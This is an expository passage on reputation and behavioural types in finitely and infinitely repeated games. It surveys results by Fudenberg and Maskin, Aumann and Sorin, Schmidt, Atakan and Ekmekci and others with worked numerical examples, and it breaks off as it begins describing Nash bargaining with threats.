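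The final phase stops this arrangement from unravelling. A player who deviates during the transition can gain at most 4 points in each of three rounds, or 12 in total. With probability ε, the other player is the behavioural type and will hold the deviator to 1 instead of 4 in every round of the final phase. Deviating therefore lowers the player's expected total if 3ε times the length of that phase is more than 12, so with ε = 0.01 the phase must last more than 400 rounds. Making the game longer extends only the main phase, so two rational players could average about 2 in a very long game, even though A is the better choice for each of them in every round and would give both of them 4.

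The theorem shows only that the bad equilibrium exists. The game also has a sequential equilibrium in which rational players choose A from the start, so the type does not determine the outcome. In round 1, the player whose turn it is to choose B chooses A instead. A behavioural opponent would respond with B in round 2, while a rational one chooses A again. After two rounds, each knows that the other is rational, and they get 4 a round from then on. Neither has any reason to imitate the behavioural type, because no payoff in the game is higher than 4.

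The bad equilibrium also depends on how players interpret unexpected moves. Fudenberg and Maskin assume that if a player deviates during the transition, the other player concludes that the deviator is a behavioural type. They note that the theorem would fail if the other player concluded that the deviator was rational. David Kreps objected that behavioural types should be the least likely to deviate from their own rule. Fudenberg and Maskin responded by changing the rule so that the type makes every possible move with some small probability during the transition. Since rational players never deviate then, anyone who does must be a behavioural type.

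### One kind of type for every target

Fudenberg and Maskin suggested that we could judge an equilibrium by how plausible its behavioural types are. Benoît and Krishna (1996), in *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games*, call this a mistake, because they can support every target payoff with the same kind of type, a player who is indifferent among all outcomes. They prove that in a two-player game, sequential equilibria can come arbitrarily close to any feasible payoffs above the minmax if the chance of such a player is small enough, the game is long enough and the players are patient enough.

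Benoît and Krishna treat a long game as an ordinary repeated game followed by an end-game of fixed length. If the end-game has several equilibria with different payoffs, the players can use them to reward or punish earlier play. Uncertainty about types is one way to create such an end-game, and a prize is another. Suppose two players in the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 have to divide a prize of 5 after the last round, and receive it only if both name the same division. They can agree on 2.5 each if both have always cooperated, and on nothing for a player who defected first. A player who defects in the last round then gains 2 in that round but loses 2.5 from the prize, so they can cooperate to the end without any uncertainty about types. In the battle of the sexes, the stage game already has equilibria that the two players rank differently, so the players don't need a prize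 or uncertainty about types.

An indifferent type can create several equilibria where the stage game has only one. Take the game with A and B again, with an end-game of 35 rounds and a prior of 0.01. In one equilibrium, everybody plays A throughout and gets 140 points. In another, everybody plays B in the first round and A in the other 34, and gets 136. A player who deviates to A in that first round gains 1 point, but an indifferent opponent would then be willing to play B for the remaining 34 rounds, and the deviator would lose 3 points in each. The expected loss is 0.01 × 3 × 34 = 1.02, slightly more than the gain.

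The two equilibria differ by only 4 points, which may be too little to deter deviations just before the end-game. Benoît and Krishna therefore put several such end-games in a row and redraw the players' types along the way, so a player who is indifferent in one end-game may be rational in the next. The combined threat can be made as large as necessary, and it supports any target in the long game before these end-games.

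The results differ in the order of their claims:

| | What comes first | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Fudenberg and Maskin | For every game and every target | there is a type, and an equilibrium close to the target |
| Benoît and Krishna | There is one kind of type | such that for every game and every target there is an equilibrium close to the target |
| A rule that works across a class | There is one rule | such that in every game of the class, every equilibrium is mostly cooperative |

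Benoît and Krishna choose the type first, as the definition requires, but they still guarantee only that some equilibrium reaches the target. Their type also has no rule of its own. It is willing to do whatever the equilibrium requires, so it plays A in one equilibrium and B in another. Its preferences stay the same from target to target, but its behaviour can change completely.

Their criticism of Fudenberg and Maskin is therefore right if players might be indifferent, since that possibility alone is compatible with almost any outcome. The criticism is weaker when the possible types follow fixed rules. Each rule in the shop's table leads to one pattern in every sequential equilibrium, so evidence about which rules people follow would help us predict the outcome.

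### The objection that types are arbitrary

One complaint about behavioural types is that an economist who can assume any type can explain almost any behaviour. Part of the complaint is that the types look irrational. Weinstein and Yildiz answer that part by proving that every fixed rule in a finitely repeated game has a "twin", a type that follows the rule for rational reasons. Their twin of the tit-for-tat type is a special case.

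Like the tit-for-tat twin, each twin plans for a few very rare types of opponent. He is far more likely to face the ordinary player 2, but then his payoff is the same whatever anyone does, so that possibility can't affect his plan.

If he meets one of the rare types, his payoff depends mostly on whether the other player makes a particular rewarding move. He thinks rewards are equally likely whatever he does, except that he is certain of a reward in the last round if he follows the rule until then. In the last round, he can't earn a future reward, but a small part of his payoff depends on choosing the right action. He doesn't know at the start which action that is, but by the last round he has learned it from the other player's moves, and it is the action the rule prescribes. Following the rule is therefore the only plan he can justify.

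Replacing a fixed rule with its twin leaves the ordinary players' sequential equilibria unchanged, under the usual assumption that only a rational player would make a move that fits none of the special types. An experimenter could not tell from the moves alone whether the subjects thought they might be facing a fixed rule or its twin.

A drawback is that the twin doesn't know his own payoffs, whereas a shop usually knows what quality costs it. If every player must know their own payoffs, the twin's payoffs can't depend on whom he meets, so he can't be indifferent only against the ordinary player 2. This is one reason Weinstein and Yildiz leave the case of known payoffs open.

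As in the prisoner's dilemma, the construction also fails if everybody knows that the payoffs are close to the original ones, which in the shop's game means less than half a point from those in the table. Low quality then still has a higher payoff than high quality, and basic is still the best response to low quality, so the only sequential equilibrium is low quality and basic in every round.

Weinstein and Yildiz have shown that behavioural types need not be irrational, but this doesn't make one rule more likely than another. A rational type could follow the rule that brings the customer an average of 3 or the one that brings her 1.2. Weinstein and Yildiz themselves point out that predictions remain highly sensitive to the set of types.

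### Cooperation without behavioural types

Other kinds of doubt can also make cooperation possible. In 1999, Abraham Neyman showed that equilibria of a long repeated prisoner's dilemma can reach almost any individually rational payoffs when the number of rounds is not quite common knowledge.

*An epistemic approach to explaining cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner’s Dilemma* (Cao, 2021) instead limits how far the players believe in each other's rationality. Both players are rational and know the number of rounds. A player has first-order strong belief in rationality if they believe the other is rational for as long as the other's moves are consistent with it. A player with second-order strong belief also believes, for as long as the moves are consistent with it, that the other has first-order strong belief. Higher orders follow the same pattern.

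A rational player defects in the last round. With first-order belief, a player expects the other to defect in the last round whatever happens, and so defects in the round before as well. Each further order adds one more round of defection at the end. Cao proves that these assumptions exclude nothing else, as long as the set of beliefs the players might hold is varied enough. In a 100-round game between two players with second-order belief, both defect in the last three rounds, but any sequence of moves is possible in the first 97.

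In those 97 rounds, a player does best to defect if they expect the other player to forgive it and go on cooperating, and to cooperate if they expect the other to respond to a defection by defecting from then on. Forgiving a defection can also be rational, if a player thinks that forgiving will restore cooperation and retaliating will end it. Cao doesn't assume that the players are in equilibrium, so their expectations may be wrong.

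The result is about as permissive as a folk theorem, since it allows 97 rounds of either mutual cooperation or mutual defection. Cao shows that rational players can cooperate even when they know which round is last, but gives no reason to expect that they will.

Limited belief in rationality also weakens the grim-trigger proof, which needs about 250 layers of such belief when the prior is 0.01. If player 2 has only two or three layers, she may expect a rational player 1 to forgive her, and so defect early despite the small chance that he is the grim-trigger type.

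## Games in which both players want the same outcome

In the following game, each player chooses A or B. They get 2 each if both choose A, 1 each if both choose B, and nothing if their choices differ. Both would prefer that they both play A in every round. But if each expects the other always to play B, neither can gain by switching alone. Always playing B is therefore an equilibrium, however many rounds there are.

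In a common-interest game, one payoff pair is strictly better for both players than every other. The two payoffs in that pair needn't be equal. The prisoner's dilemma is not a common-interest game, because a player who exploits a cooperator gets more than they would from mutual cooperation. Common-interest games should be the easiest class for a cooperative type, because the players want the same outcome and can differ only in what they expect from each other.

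### Types with short memories

In the theorem by Aumann and Sorin, each player thinks the other is probably rational, but with a small probability ε follows a fixed rule instead. Each rule may depend only on the other player's last ℓ moves, for some fixed number ℓ. Tit-for-tat qualifies, with ℓ = 1, but grim trigger doesn't, because a single defection affects all its later moves. Every constant rule, such as "always A" or "always B", must have some positive probability.

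If ε is small enough and the game is long enough, there is at least one Nash equilibrium in which neither player randomises, and all such equilibria give average payoffs close to the best pair. This holds both for games with a known number of rounds and for games in which patient players discount the future.

The proof is easiest to follow in the example above when the only possible rules are "always A" and "always B", each with a prior of 0.01.

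1. Suppose that in some equilibrium without randomising, two rational players don't always both play A. Take the first round in which one of them plays B, and call that player 1.
2. Let player 1 play A in that round instead, and keep playing A. A rational player 1 would have played B, so player 2 concludes that he follows "always A".
3. Her best reply to that rule is to play A in every remaining round. She might really meet the rule, so her equilibrium strategy must already include this reply.
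4. Player 1 therefore loses at most 2 points in the round where he departs from the equilibrium, and gets 2 in every later round.

Player 1 can get at least 2(N−1) points in N rounds against a rational player 2 by departing in this way. If she turns out to follow "always B", he can switch back after two rounds, so that possibility hardly matters. His equilibrium strategy must do about as well, and he loses at least 1 point in every uncooperative round. Two rational players therefore have at most two uncooperative rounds, whether N is 10 or 10,000. For instance, both might play B in round 1 and A afterwards. Either player would lose a point by playing A in round 1 and gain nothing later.

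If the rules have a memory of ℓ rounds, player 2 can't immediately tell which rule she is facing, but she can find out by trying every sequence of ℓ moves. With two actions, this takes at most ℓ × 2^ℓ + 1 rounds, which is 3 rounds for ℓ = 1 and 25 for ℓ = 3. Her experiments do no lasting harm, because they stop affecting the rule's choices after ℓ rounds.

Player 2 therefore loses at most some fixed number of points, C, by experimenting. Averaged over the possible rules, her equilibrium strategy earns at most C points less than the best reply to each rule. If "always A" has a tenth of the total probability of these rules, her strategy earns at most 10C points less than the best reply to that rule. In a long game, she must then play A in nearly every round against a player who always does, so player 1 can secure nearly 2 points a round by imitating "always A".

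Neither condition on the rules depends on the payoffs, so the same mixture of rules works in every common-interest game with the same moves, although the necessary ε and length vary. A single rule has to depend on the payoffs, as shown earlier, but a mixture of all the constant rules doesn't, because a rational player who knows the payoffs can choose which rule to imitate. If the only possible rule were "always B", however, the players could again be stuck with B for ever.

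Constant rules can also help when there are infinitely many moves to choose from. In Rasmusen's (2017) *Incomplete Information in Repeated Coordination Games*, two players each choose a number from 0 to 100. If the numbers match, both players get that number of points, and otherwise they lose points. With a small probability, a player must play one randomly drawn number for the whole game.

In Rasmusen's example, there are 20 rounds and a mismatch scores −500. Two players who always choose 5 get 20 × 5 = 100 points each. If one of them opens with 100 instead, the other thinks this player will keep choosing 100 and switches to it from round 2. The deviating player gets −500 + 19 × 100 = 1,400 points, so always choosing 5 is not an equilibrium. These payoffs rule out settling on any number below 70, since 20 × 70 = 1,400. (Rasmusen puts the limit at 92.5, which doesn't follow from them.) In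 a game of 1,000 rounds, the limit rises to 99.4.

In his introduction, Rasmusen extends the result to every perfect Bayesian equilibrium, a concept closely related to sequential equilibrium, but his proposition covers only equilibria in which no player randomises. The argument can also fail with four players. If one switches to 100, the other three may prefer to stay together at 5, because a player who leaves a group of three to form a pair can lose more from being in a smaller group than they gain from the higher number.

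### Grudges and alter egos

The limit on memory is essential. In another game from Aumann and Sorin, the moves are A, B and C. Each player gets 3 if both play A, 2 if both play B, and 1 if one plays A and the other plays B. If either plays C, both get nothing. Suppose one possible type of player 1 plays A until player 2 plays A, and then plays C forever. Until player 2 plays A, she can't distinguish this type from one who always plays A.

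Now suppose that rational players always play B and each earn 2 a round. If player 1 switches to A, player 2 can keep playing B and earn 1 a round, or switch to A too. Switching earns her 3 a round against "always A", but 3 only once against the grudge-holder. If the grudge-holder is more than twice as likely as "always A", she does better in a long game by staying with B. Player 1 would then earn 1 a round instead of 2, so he doesn't switch.

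Even a player with a one-round memory could hold such a grudge if its rule could also depend on its own moves, because it could play C whenever it had just played C. With three players, two can sustain a grudge against the third by responding to each other's moves. Aumann and Sorin's theorem therefore covers only two-player games in which each player's rule depends only on the other player's moves.

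Anderlini and Sabourian (1995), in *Cooperation and Effective Computability*, study two-player common-interest games with infinitely many rounds and no discounting. They put no limit on memory but require that every strategy be a computer program and that a program be able to calculate the probabilities of the possible types. If enough different programs are possible, the best payoff pair is the only one that remains in equilibrium as the chance of meeting a fixed program goes to zero.

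A player can signal good intentions by using a program that works through a list of possibly uncooperative programs. In each early round, it calculates what the next program on the list would do and does something else, which rules that program out. If the signalling program has a prior of one in a million, it continues until the programs it hasn't ruled out have a total prior below one in a hundred million. The partner must then think that the signalling program is at least 100 times as likely as all of those together. From then on, the signalling program always plays the good action, and the partner does best to join in.

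The program needs its own prior to determine when to stop, and that prior depends on its own code. The recursion theorem, a result in computer science, guarantees that such a program exists. In *Cooperation and Computability in N-Player Games*, Anderlini and Sabourian (1997) extend the method to any finite number of players, who signal one after another. The method fails with infinitely many players.

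Evans and Thomas (2000) showed in *Cooperation and Punishment* how much this result depends on which programs are possible. For any friendly rule, they construct an alter ego that makes the same moves as long as the partner keeps to a bad equilibrium, but punishes her forever if she leaves it. She can't tell the alter ego from the friendly rule without leaving the equilibrium, and if alter egos are likely enough, she won't take the risk. The grudge-holder is such an alter ego for "always A".

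Anderlini and Sabourian exclude some alter egos by allowing only programs that produce a move after every history or after none. Evans and Thomas find this hard to justify. They argue that a player who considers a program possible should also be free to consider a slightly altered copy possible.

### Equilibria in which players randomise

Suppose both players get 1 if both play A, and 0 otherwise. The only possible rules are again the constant ones. Aumann and Sorin describe a Nash equilibrium of this game with an average payoff of only about ¾.

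In round 1, each player chooses A or B with roughly equal probability. If they make the same choice, both play A from then on. If their choices differ, the player who chose A keeps playing A, and the one who chose B keeps playing B for half the game before switching to A. If that player switches sooner, the other plays B to the end as punishment. The players therefore have a roughly even chance of getting nearly the full payoff or half of it.

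Suppose the game lasts 1,000 rounds, player 2 was the one who chose B, and she thinks there is a 1% chance that player 1 always plays A. Waiting until halfway earns her 500 points. If she joins in at round 2, she gets 999 points if he always plays A but only 1 if he is rational, so her expected total is about 11. In an equilibrium without randomising, an unexpected A would have convinced her that he always plays A. In this equilibrium, a rational player 1 also plays A about half the time, so she learns almost nothing from seeing it. Similar equilibria can produce any average payoff between 0 and 1.

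Thomas and Cripps (1997), in *Reputation and Perfection in Repeated Common Interest Games*, found low payoffs even when they ruled out threats that nobody would want to carry out. In their model, the players are equally patient, the game has no last round, and only player 1 might follow "always A". Pei (2023), in *Lecture 5*, sets out a sequential equilibrium of this kind for the same game:

- In each of the first M rounds, player 2 plays B. A rational player 1 usually plays A, but plays B with a small probability.
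- If player 1 has played A in all M rounds, both play A from then on.
- If player 1 plays B sooner, they move to a mixture of good and bad rounds that is worth as much to him as continuing to play A would have been.
- If player 2 happens to play A in the same round in which player 1 first plays B, both play B for ever.

Player 2 could gain a point by playing A early, but she would risk losing all future cooperation. If the discount factor δ is 0.999, a chance of B between about 0.1% and 0.6% in each round is enough to deter her. Because this chance is so small, each A from player 1 raises her belief in the rule only slightly, and the bad phase can last a long time.

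We can calculate how long. With m rounds of the phase left, counting the current one, she is willing to play B if the total probability of A from player 1 is at most

δ^m / (1 − δ + δ^m).

Multiplying these limits over all M rounds gives the largest possible chance that player 1 plays A throughout the phase. When the players are very patient, this chance is close to e^(1 − 1/v), where v = δ^M is their average discounted payoff. By Bayes' rule, player 2's belief in "always A" at the end of the phase is the prior divided by this chance. Since a belief can't exceed 1, a payoff of v is possible if the prior is below about e^(1 − 1/v).

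| Average payoff v, where full cooperation gives 1 | Possible if the prior on "always A" is below about |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 37% |
| 0.2 | 1.8% |
| 0.1 | 0.012% |

With a prior of 0.01 and δ = 0.999, the bad phase can last about 1,700 rounds and leave each player with an average payoff of 0.18.

"Always A" does better in some other games. In the game from the previous section where both players get 4 from A, a player always earns 1 point more from A than from B. By a theorem that Pei attributes to Chan (2000), "always A" secures the best payoff there. In the last round in which a rational player 1 might reveal himself by playing B, he would immediately lose a point by doing so and couldn't get higher payoffs later than if he played A. So he plays A in that round too. The same argument then applies to each earlier round, which rules out the bad phase.

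The order of moves also matters. In *Reputation in Long-Run Relationships* (Atakan and Ekmekci, 2012), the players move one after the other within each round, and a patient player 1 gets his best payoff in every perfect Bayesian equilibrium. Suppose player 2 moves first and plays A near the end of the bad phase. Player 1 sees this before he moves. Imitating "always A" is worth almost 1 to him, so he will punish her only if punishing is worth as much. But the players always get the same payoff in this game, so punishment would also leave her with almost 1, and the threat of it would not deter her from playing A.

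Noise can help too. *Reputation with Long Run Players and Imperfect Observation* (Atakan and Ekmekci, 2009) keeps simultaneous moves but lets player 1 see player 2's moves only imperfectly. However small the noise, a sufficiently patient player 1 gets close to his best payoff in every Nash equilibrium, including those in which players randomise. The possible types must include "always A" and can include any other rules with finitely many internal states, even grudge-holders. A grudge-holder who occasionally misreads player 2's moves will sooner or later punish her for something she didn't do, so she can eventually tell him apart from "always A".

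### Punishing harder each time

Evans and Thomas also found a rule that works when there is no noise, whatever other types are possible. A player using this rule plays the good action until the other player fails to do so. After a failure in round t, the player punishes just long enough to bring the other player's average payoff below 1/t, however much that other player had earned before, and then returns to the good action. In the game where only mutual A pays, a failure in round 10 leads to 91 rounds of B, and a failure in round 100 leads to 9,901.

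Against this rule, a player who keeps failing gets a long-run average payoff of zero. If player 2 faced that prospect, she would gain by trying steady cooperation even if she thought the chance of meeting the rule was one in a million. Alter egos can't deter her, because she would lose almost nothing by trying.

In every Nash equilibrium, whether or not the players randomise, their payoffs therefore approach the best pair as the chance of meeting a fixed rule goes to zero. This holds even if only player 1 might be the follower. In some games, the follower has to randomise to punish as harshly as possible. For example, in the game that pays 2 for mutual A and 1 for mutual B, playing A with probability ⅓ limits the other player to an expected payoff of ⅔.

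Guaranteeing efficient payoffs requires some rules that punish severely. Evans and Thomas prove that including a set of rules among the possible types can't guarantee efficient payoffs if every rule in the set punishes in at most some fixed share of rounds below 100%.

| Result | Possible types | Equilibria covered | Length of game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aumann and Sorin | Rules with short memories, including every constant rule | Nash, without randomising | Long, or indefinite with patient players |
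| Rasmusen | Players stuck with one number | Without randomising | Long |
| Anderlini and Sabourian | A large set of computer programs | Those in which each player uses a single program | Infinite, no discounting |
| Atakan and Ekmekci, with noise | "Always A" and other rules with finitely many states | All Nash | Indefinite, patient players |
| Evans and Thomas | The ever-harsher rule and any others | All Nash | Infinite, no discounting |

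Evans and Thomas come closest to a single rule for all common-interest games, since the rule's instructions make sense in any of them. But their theorem requires players to care only about their average payoff over infinitely many rounds. In a 1,000-round game, nobody can carry out a punishment of 9,901 rounds. They leave open whether any rule would work for equally patient players who discount the future. Their theorem also limits only average payoffs, not the number of uncooperative rounds.

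The definition of a rule that works across a class requires a result that covers every sequential equilibrium. For games with a known last round, the results in the table cover only equilibria in which players do not randomise, so none of them meets this requirement.

### When the players prefer different outcomes

In the battle of the sexes, when the players meet, each gets 2 at their own favourite place and 1 at the other's. If constant rules are possible, a long game has no equilibrium without randomising. In such an equilibrium, the players' average payoffs would add up to at most 3, so one of them would get no more than 1.5. That player could do better by imitating a rule of always going to their own favourite place, because the other would give in and the imitator would get nearly 2.

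The argument that secures the best outcome in a common-interest game would here guarantee each player nearly 2, but their payoffs can total at most 3, so the assumed equilibrium can't exist. Aumann and Sorin conjecture that equilibrium also fails to exist in every other game where no single outcome is best for both players, at least for some sets of rules with short memories.

Rasmusen finds that the equilibrium in which both players randomise in every round survives, because if one player keeps going to their own favourite place, the other can attribute it to chance. Each player does worse in this equilibrium than in one where they always give in to the other.

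## Games with conflict over who gets more

In the battle of the sexes, a player can act like a type that always goes to its own favourite place. If the other player gives in, the first gets 2 a round and the other gets 1. But if both try this, they go to different places and get nothing until one gives in. Unlike in a common-interest game, each player is trying to gain at the other's expense. Let A be player 1's favourite place and B player 2's.

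### One patient player and many opponents

The conflict is easiest to resolve when only one player cares about the future. Suppose player 1 plays every round, each time against a new player 2 who plays only once and has seen all the earlier rounds. Player 1's commitment payoff is the most he could get if he publicly committed to one action forever and his opponents chose their best reply. In the battle of the sexes, it is 2.

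Levine and Fudenberg (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, assume a positive prior on a type that always plays this action. They prove that a sufficiently patient player 1 then gets at least nearly his commitment payoff in every Nash equilibrium. The proof counts how often his opponents can fail to give him the reply he wants. With a prior of 0.01 on "always A", it goes as follows:

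1. If player 2 thinks player 1 will play A with probability p, she expects p from playing A and 2(1 − p) from playing B. She therefore plays B only if p is at most ⅔.
2. Suppose player 1 plays A in such a round. The "always A" type was certain to do so, so by Bayes' rule the next opponent's belief in that type is at least 1.5 times as high.
3. The belief starts at 0.01 and can't exceed 1. Multiplying it by 1.5 eleven times gives about 0.86, and a twelfth time would take it above 1. Player 1 can therefore meet at most eleven opponents who are willing to play B.
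4. A rational player 1 could play A in every round. At worst he would get nothing in the first eleven rounds and 2 in every later one, an average discounted payoff of 2δ¹¹. His equilibrium strategy must earn at least as much.

This guarantees him 1.79 if his discount factor δ is 0.99, and 1.98 if it is 0.999. *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) stresses that the argument relies on player 1 expecting to play a great many rounds. With δ at 0.9, the guarantee is only 0.63, less than the ⅔ he can secure without any reputation by playing A a third of the time.

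The opponents don't have to be convinced that player 1 is the insistent type. If a rational player 1 would also play A in every round, the opponents' belief in that type stays at 0.01, but they expect A anyway and go along with it. The count also doesn't depend on which other types are possible, only on the prior on "always A" and on how likely each opponent thinks A is.

The opponents do have to see what player 1 would have done. Schmidt gives the example of a buyer who decides whether to buy before the seller chooses the quality. If buyers stay away, they never find out that the seller would have provided high quality, so the seller can't build a reputation for it. Levine and Fudenberg's guarantee is weaker in such games.

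### A high payoff without cooperation

In the battle of the sexes, player 1 can average nearly 2 only if the players meet at his favourite place in almost every round. Li and Pei point out that reputation therefore determines his behaviour as well as his payoff. The outcome is efficient but favours player 1, and each opponent gets 1.

In other games, the patient player can earn a high payoff with much less cooperation. One example is the earlier game between a shop and its customers, changed so that each customer visits only once. The shop's best commitment is to high quality, which earns it 2 a round and gives each customer 3. It would earn 3 by selling the premium product at low quality, but the customer would then get nothing.

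However, a customer is willing to buy the premium product whenever the chance of high quality is at least one half. A shop that provides high quality exactly half the time earns an average of 2.5 per round when customers buy premium. Li and Pei's theorem implies that there are equilibria in which a patient shop provides high quality only about a third of the time. In two thirds of the rounds, it provides high quality half the time and customers buy premium. In the other rounds, it provides low quality, customers buy basic, and the shop earns 1 per round.

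| | Shop's average payoff | Customers' average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| High quality in every round | 2 | 3 |
| High quality in a third of rounds | 2 | 1.33 |

The shop has no reason to prefer the first arrangement, although it is much better for the customers. The possibility of an honest type rules out equilibria in which a patient shop gets much less than 2, but it doesn't determine which of these two arrangements occurs.

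What the customers demand has more effect on the worst case. If a government paid them half a point for buying the basic product, they would buy premium only if the chance of high quality was at least ¾. The lowest share of rounds with high quality would then rise from one third to three fifths, according to Li and Pei's formula.

### When both players care about the future

The counting argument assumes that player 2 plays her best reply whenever she thinks A is likely enough. A player who stays for many rounds may play something else to test player 1, build a reputation of her own, or avoid a punishment she expects if she gives in.

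Schmidt found a condition that limits these possibilities. A game has conflicting interests with respect to player 1 if the action he would most like to commit to holds player 2 to her minmax payoff. In such a game, player 2 risks nothing by playing her best reply to that action, because she can always secure at least her minmax payoff afterwards.

The chain-store game meets the condition. Suppose the established firm faces the same competitor in every round. If the competitor stays out, the firm gets 3 and the competitor gets 0. If the competitor enters, the firm can accommodate it, so that the firm gets 1 and the competitor gets 2, or fight, so that the competitor loses 1 point. The firm would like to commit to fighting, because the competitor would then stay out and get 0, its minmax payoff.

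A competitor that enters despite expecting a fight must hope that the firm will soon give way. If the competitor's discount factor is 0.9, even permanent surrender is worth at most 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20 points, so losing 1 point is justified only if the chance of surrender is at least 1 in 21. If the firm keeps fighting instead, the competitor's belief that it is committed to fighting rises by at least 5% over the following rounds. That can happen only a limited number of times, so the counting argument applies again.

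Schmidt shows that in every game with conflicting interests, player 1 gets at least nearly his commitment payoff in every Nash equilibrium if he is patient enough compared with player 2. This holds for any positive prior on the committed type, whatever other types are possible. But the more patient player 2 is, the more often testing him can be worthwhile for her. With a discount factor of 0.99, his surrender could be worth 200 points to her, so a 1 in 201 chance of it would justify a fight, and she would then learn very little from each failed test.

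The chain-store game also has conflicting interests with respect to the competitor, who would like to commit to entering every time. Doing so would give the competitor 2 and hold the firm to 1, the firm's minmax payoff. If each side might be committed, they can't both be guaranteed the payoff from their preferred commitment. The guarantee goes to whichever side is sufficiently more patient, provided the other is probably rational.

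The prisoner's dilemma also formally has conflicting interests, but the guarantee is useless there. The single action a player would most like to commit to is defection, which earns a payoff of 1 in the running example, and a player can get that without a reputation. Schmidt observes that the problem in this game is how to commit to cooperating.

### Why the condition is necessary

The simultaneous-move battle of the sexes doesn't have conflicting interests. Player 2 gets 1 if she goes along with "always A", but player 1 could hold her down to ⅔ by randomising. She may therefore fear that giving in will lead to something worse.

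Schmidt shows how such a fear can sustain a bad equilibrium. In his example, both players want the same outcome, which gives player 1 a payoff of 10. Player 1 is rational with probability 0.8, committed to the good action with probability 0.1, and indifferent to all outcomes with probability 0.1. All three types play the good action in every round. Player 2 plays her best reply in 19 rounds out of every 20. In the twentieth she does not, and both players get nothing.

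If she played her best reply in the twentieth round too, the indifferent type would switch to the bad action forever. She would rather lose one round in 20 than take that risk. Player 1 averages 9.5 instead of 10 and can't improve on that, because he already plays the good action every time and any other move would prove that he isn't committed to it.

The same construction works in every game without conflicting interests, unless player 1's commitment payoff is no better than his minmax payoff. It produces a set of types, with the rational type as likely as we wish, for which some sequential equilibrium keeps player 1 below his commitment payoff, however patient he is. Conflicting interests are therefore necessary and sufficient for a guarantee that holds whatever other types are possible.

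A lower guarantee holds without it. In *Reputation in perturbed repeated games*, Thomas, Cripps and Schmidt find the exact lower bound on the payoff of a player who might be committed to one action. In the battle of the sexes, this bound follows from player 2's minmax payoff. Against a player who always plays A, she gets 1 when she joins him and nothing when she doesn't. Since she can secure ⅔ by randomising, she must join him at least two thirds of the time, which gives player 1 at least 4/3.

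That is less than the 1.5 each would get by taking turns. Thomas and colleagues add that more elaborate committed types, whose moves depend on the history in any finitely complicated way, can't raise the guaranteed minimum payoff.

### Equally patient players

Even this floor requires player 1 to be far more patient than player 2. Cripps and Thomas (2000), in *Some Asymptotic Results in Discounted Repeated Games of One-Sided Incomplete Information*, study the case where both are equally patient. They use a battle of the sexes that pays 3 and 1 instead of 2 and 1, so each player's minmax payoff is ¾. Player 1 is either an ordinary player or a type that prefers A whatever player 2 does.

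If player 1 is far more patient, he gets at least three quarters of 3, or 2.25. If the players are equally patient, he gets only about ¾ in some Nash equilibria. Cripps and Thomas construct one of these by starting with the last phase and adding earlier ones. The payoffs below are what each player expects from the start of each phase when both are very patient.

| Phase, from last to first | Player 1 | Player 2 |
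|---|---|---|
| They meet at A for ever | 3 | 1 |
| Before that, they stay apart for many rounds | 2.25 | 0.75 |
| Before that, player 1 gives in with probability ½ | 2.25 | 1.25 |
| Before that, they stay apart again | 1.35 | 0.75 |
| Before that, player 1 gives in with probability ½ | 1.35 | 1.7 |
| Before that, they stay apart again | 0.75 | 0.94 |

While the players choose different actions, player 1 plays A and player 2 plays B. Player 2 accepts this as long as she expects a payoff of at least ¾ overall, because player 1 would hold her to ¾ if she switched to A too soon. This condition alone limits how long they can keep choosing different actions, so player 1 still gets 2.25 in the second row.

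The chance that he gives in removes the limit. If he does, they divide the remaining rounds between the two places so that he gets exactly what he would have got by holding out, and Player 2 gets the rest of the 4 points available in each round. When he expects 2.25 a round from holding out, she gets 1.75 if he gives in and 0.75 if he doesn't, or 1.25 on average. Because she expects more, she will accept another long period apart, which lowers his payoff further.

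A player who always plays A has to hold out at both of these moments, and the total probability of giving in is ½ each time. The equilibrium therefore works as long as the prior probability of that type is at most ¼, and even at ¼ player 1 can gain nothing from the possibility of being committed.

Pei describes a broader result by Chan (2000) for sequential equilibria. If the players are equally patient and the prior probability that player 1 is a type that always plays the same action is small enough, player 1 can get any achievable payoff above his minmax, except in two classes of games. In the first, the committed action is strictly dominant and gives player 1 his best individually rational payoff. In the second, games of strictly conflicting interests, committing gives player 1 that best payoff while holding player 2 to her minmax. The simultaneous battle of the sexes is in neither class.

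Changing the order of moves helps here, as it does in common-interest games. In *Reputation with Long Run Players* (Atakan and Ekmekci 2008), player 2 chooses a place first in each round, and player 1 sees her choice before making his own. If only player 1 might be committed, both players are equally patient, and other fixed types are rare enough, player 1 gets nearly 2 in every perfect Bayesian equilibrium. As before, he can't punish her for choosing A without hurting himself.

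### When both players might be insistent

Suppose that in this sequential game each player might be committed to their own favourite place. Atakan and Ekmekci show that play then resembles a war of attrition. Both players insist on their favourite and get nothing until one gives in. From then on, the player who gave in gets 1 a round and the other gets 2.

Each player gives in with a probability of about 1% per round, which makes the other indifferent between holding out and giving in. A player who holds out for a round forgoes the 1 point available from giving in, but gains 1 point in every later round if the opponent gives in first. With a discount factor of 0.99, that gain is worth about 100 points, so a chance of about 1% of getting it offsets the forgone point. Since either player might give in, the fight lasts about 50 rounds on average.

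If the two priors are equal, each player gives in immediately with at most this small probability. A rational player expects a payoff of 1, the same as they would get by giving in at the start. Together the players expect 2 out of a possible 3, so fighting wastes a third of the game's value.

Patience doesn't reduce the waste. With a discount factor of 0.999, the fight lasts about 500 rounds on average, and the players still lose a third of the total. No fixed number of uncooperative rounds is enough for all patient players.

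A difference in initial reputation shortens the fight. Suppose the prior probability of being committed is 0.02 for player 1 and 0.01 for player 2. Their reputations grow at the same rate but must reach certainty at the same moment, because otherwise one player would go on fighting an opponent who was certain never to give in. Player 2 therefore gives in at once with probability ½. If she doesn't, the belief that she is committed rises from 0.01 to 0.02, and they fight on equal terms. At the start, player 1's expected payoff is now 1.5, while player 2's is still 1.

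### Bargaining over a contract

Abreu and Pearce (2007), in *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts*, found a setting in which the same kind of conflict leads to a single efficient division. Two equally patient players play a stage game in every round while they bargain over how to play it from then on. Each demands an average payoff, which amounts to offering the other the best payoff still available. If either accepts the other's offer, they sign an enforceable contract and the bargaining ends.

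Each player might be one of several behavioural types, which announce at the start how they will bargain and then do exactly that. A rational player can make the same announcement but give in later.

Abreu and Pearce's prediction comes from a theory that John Nash published in 1953, called Nash bargaining with threats. It has two stages.

1. Each player chooses a threat, the action they will take if there is no agreement. The two threats together give disagreement payoffs d₁ and d₂.
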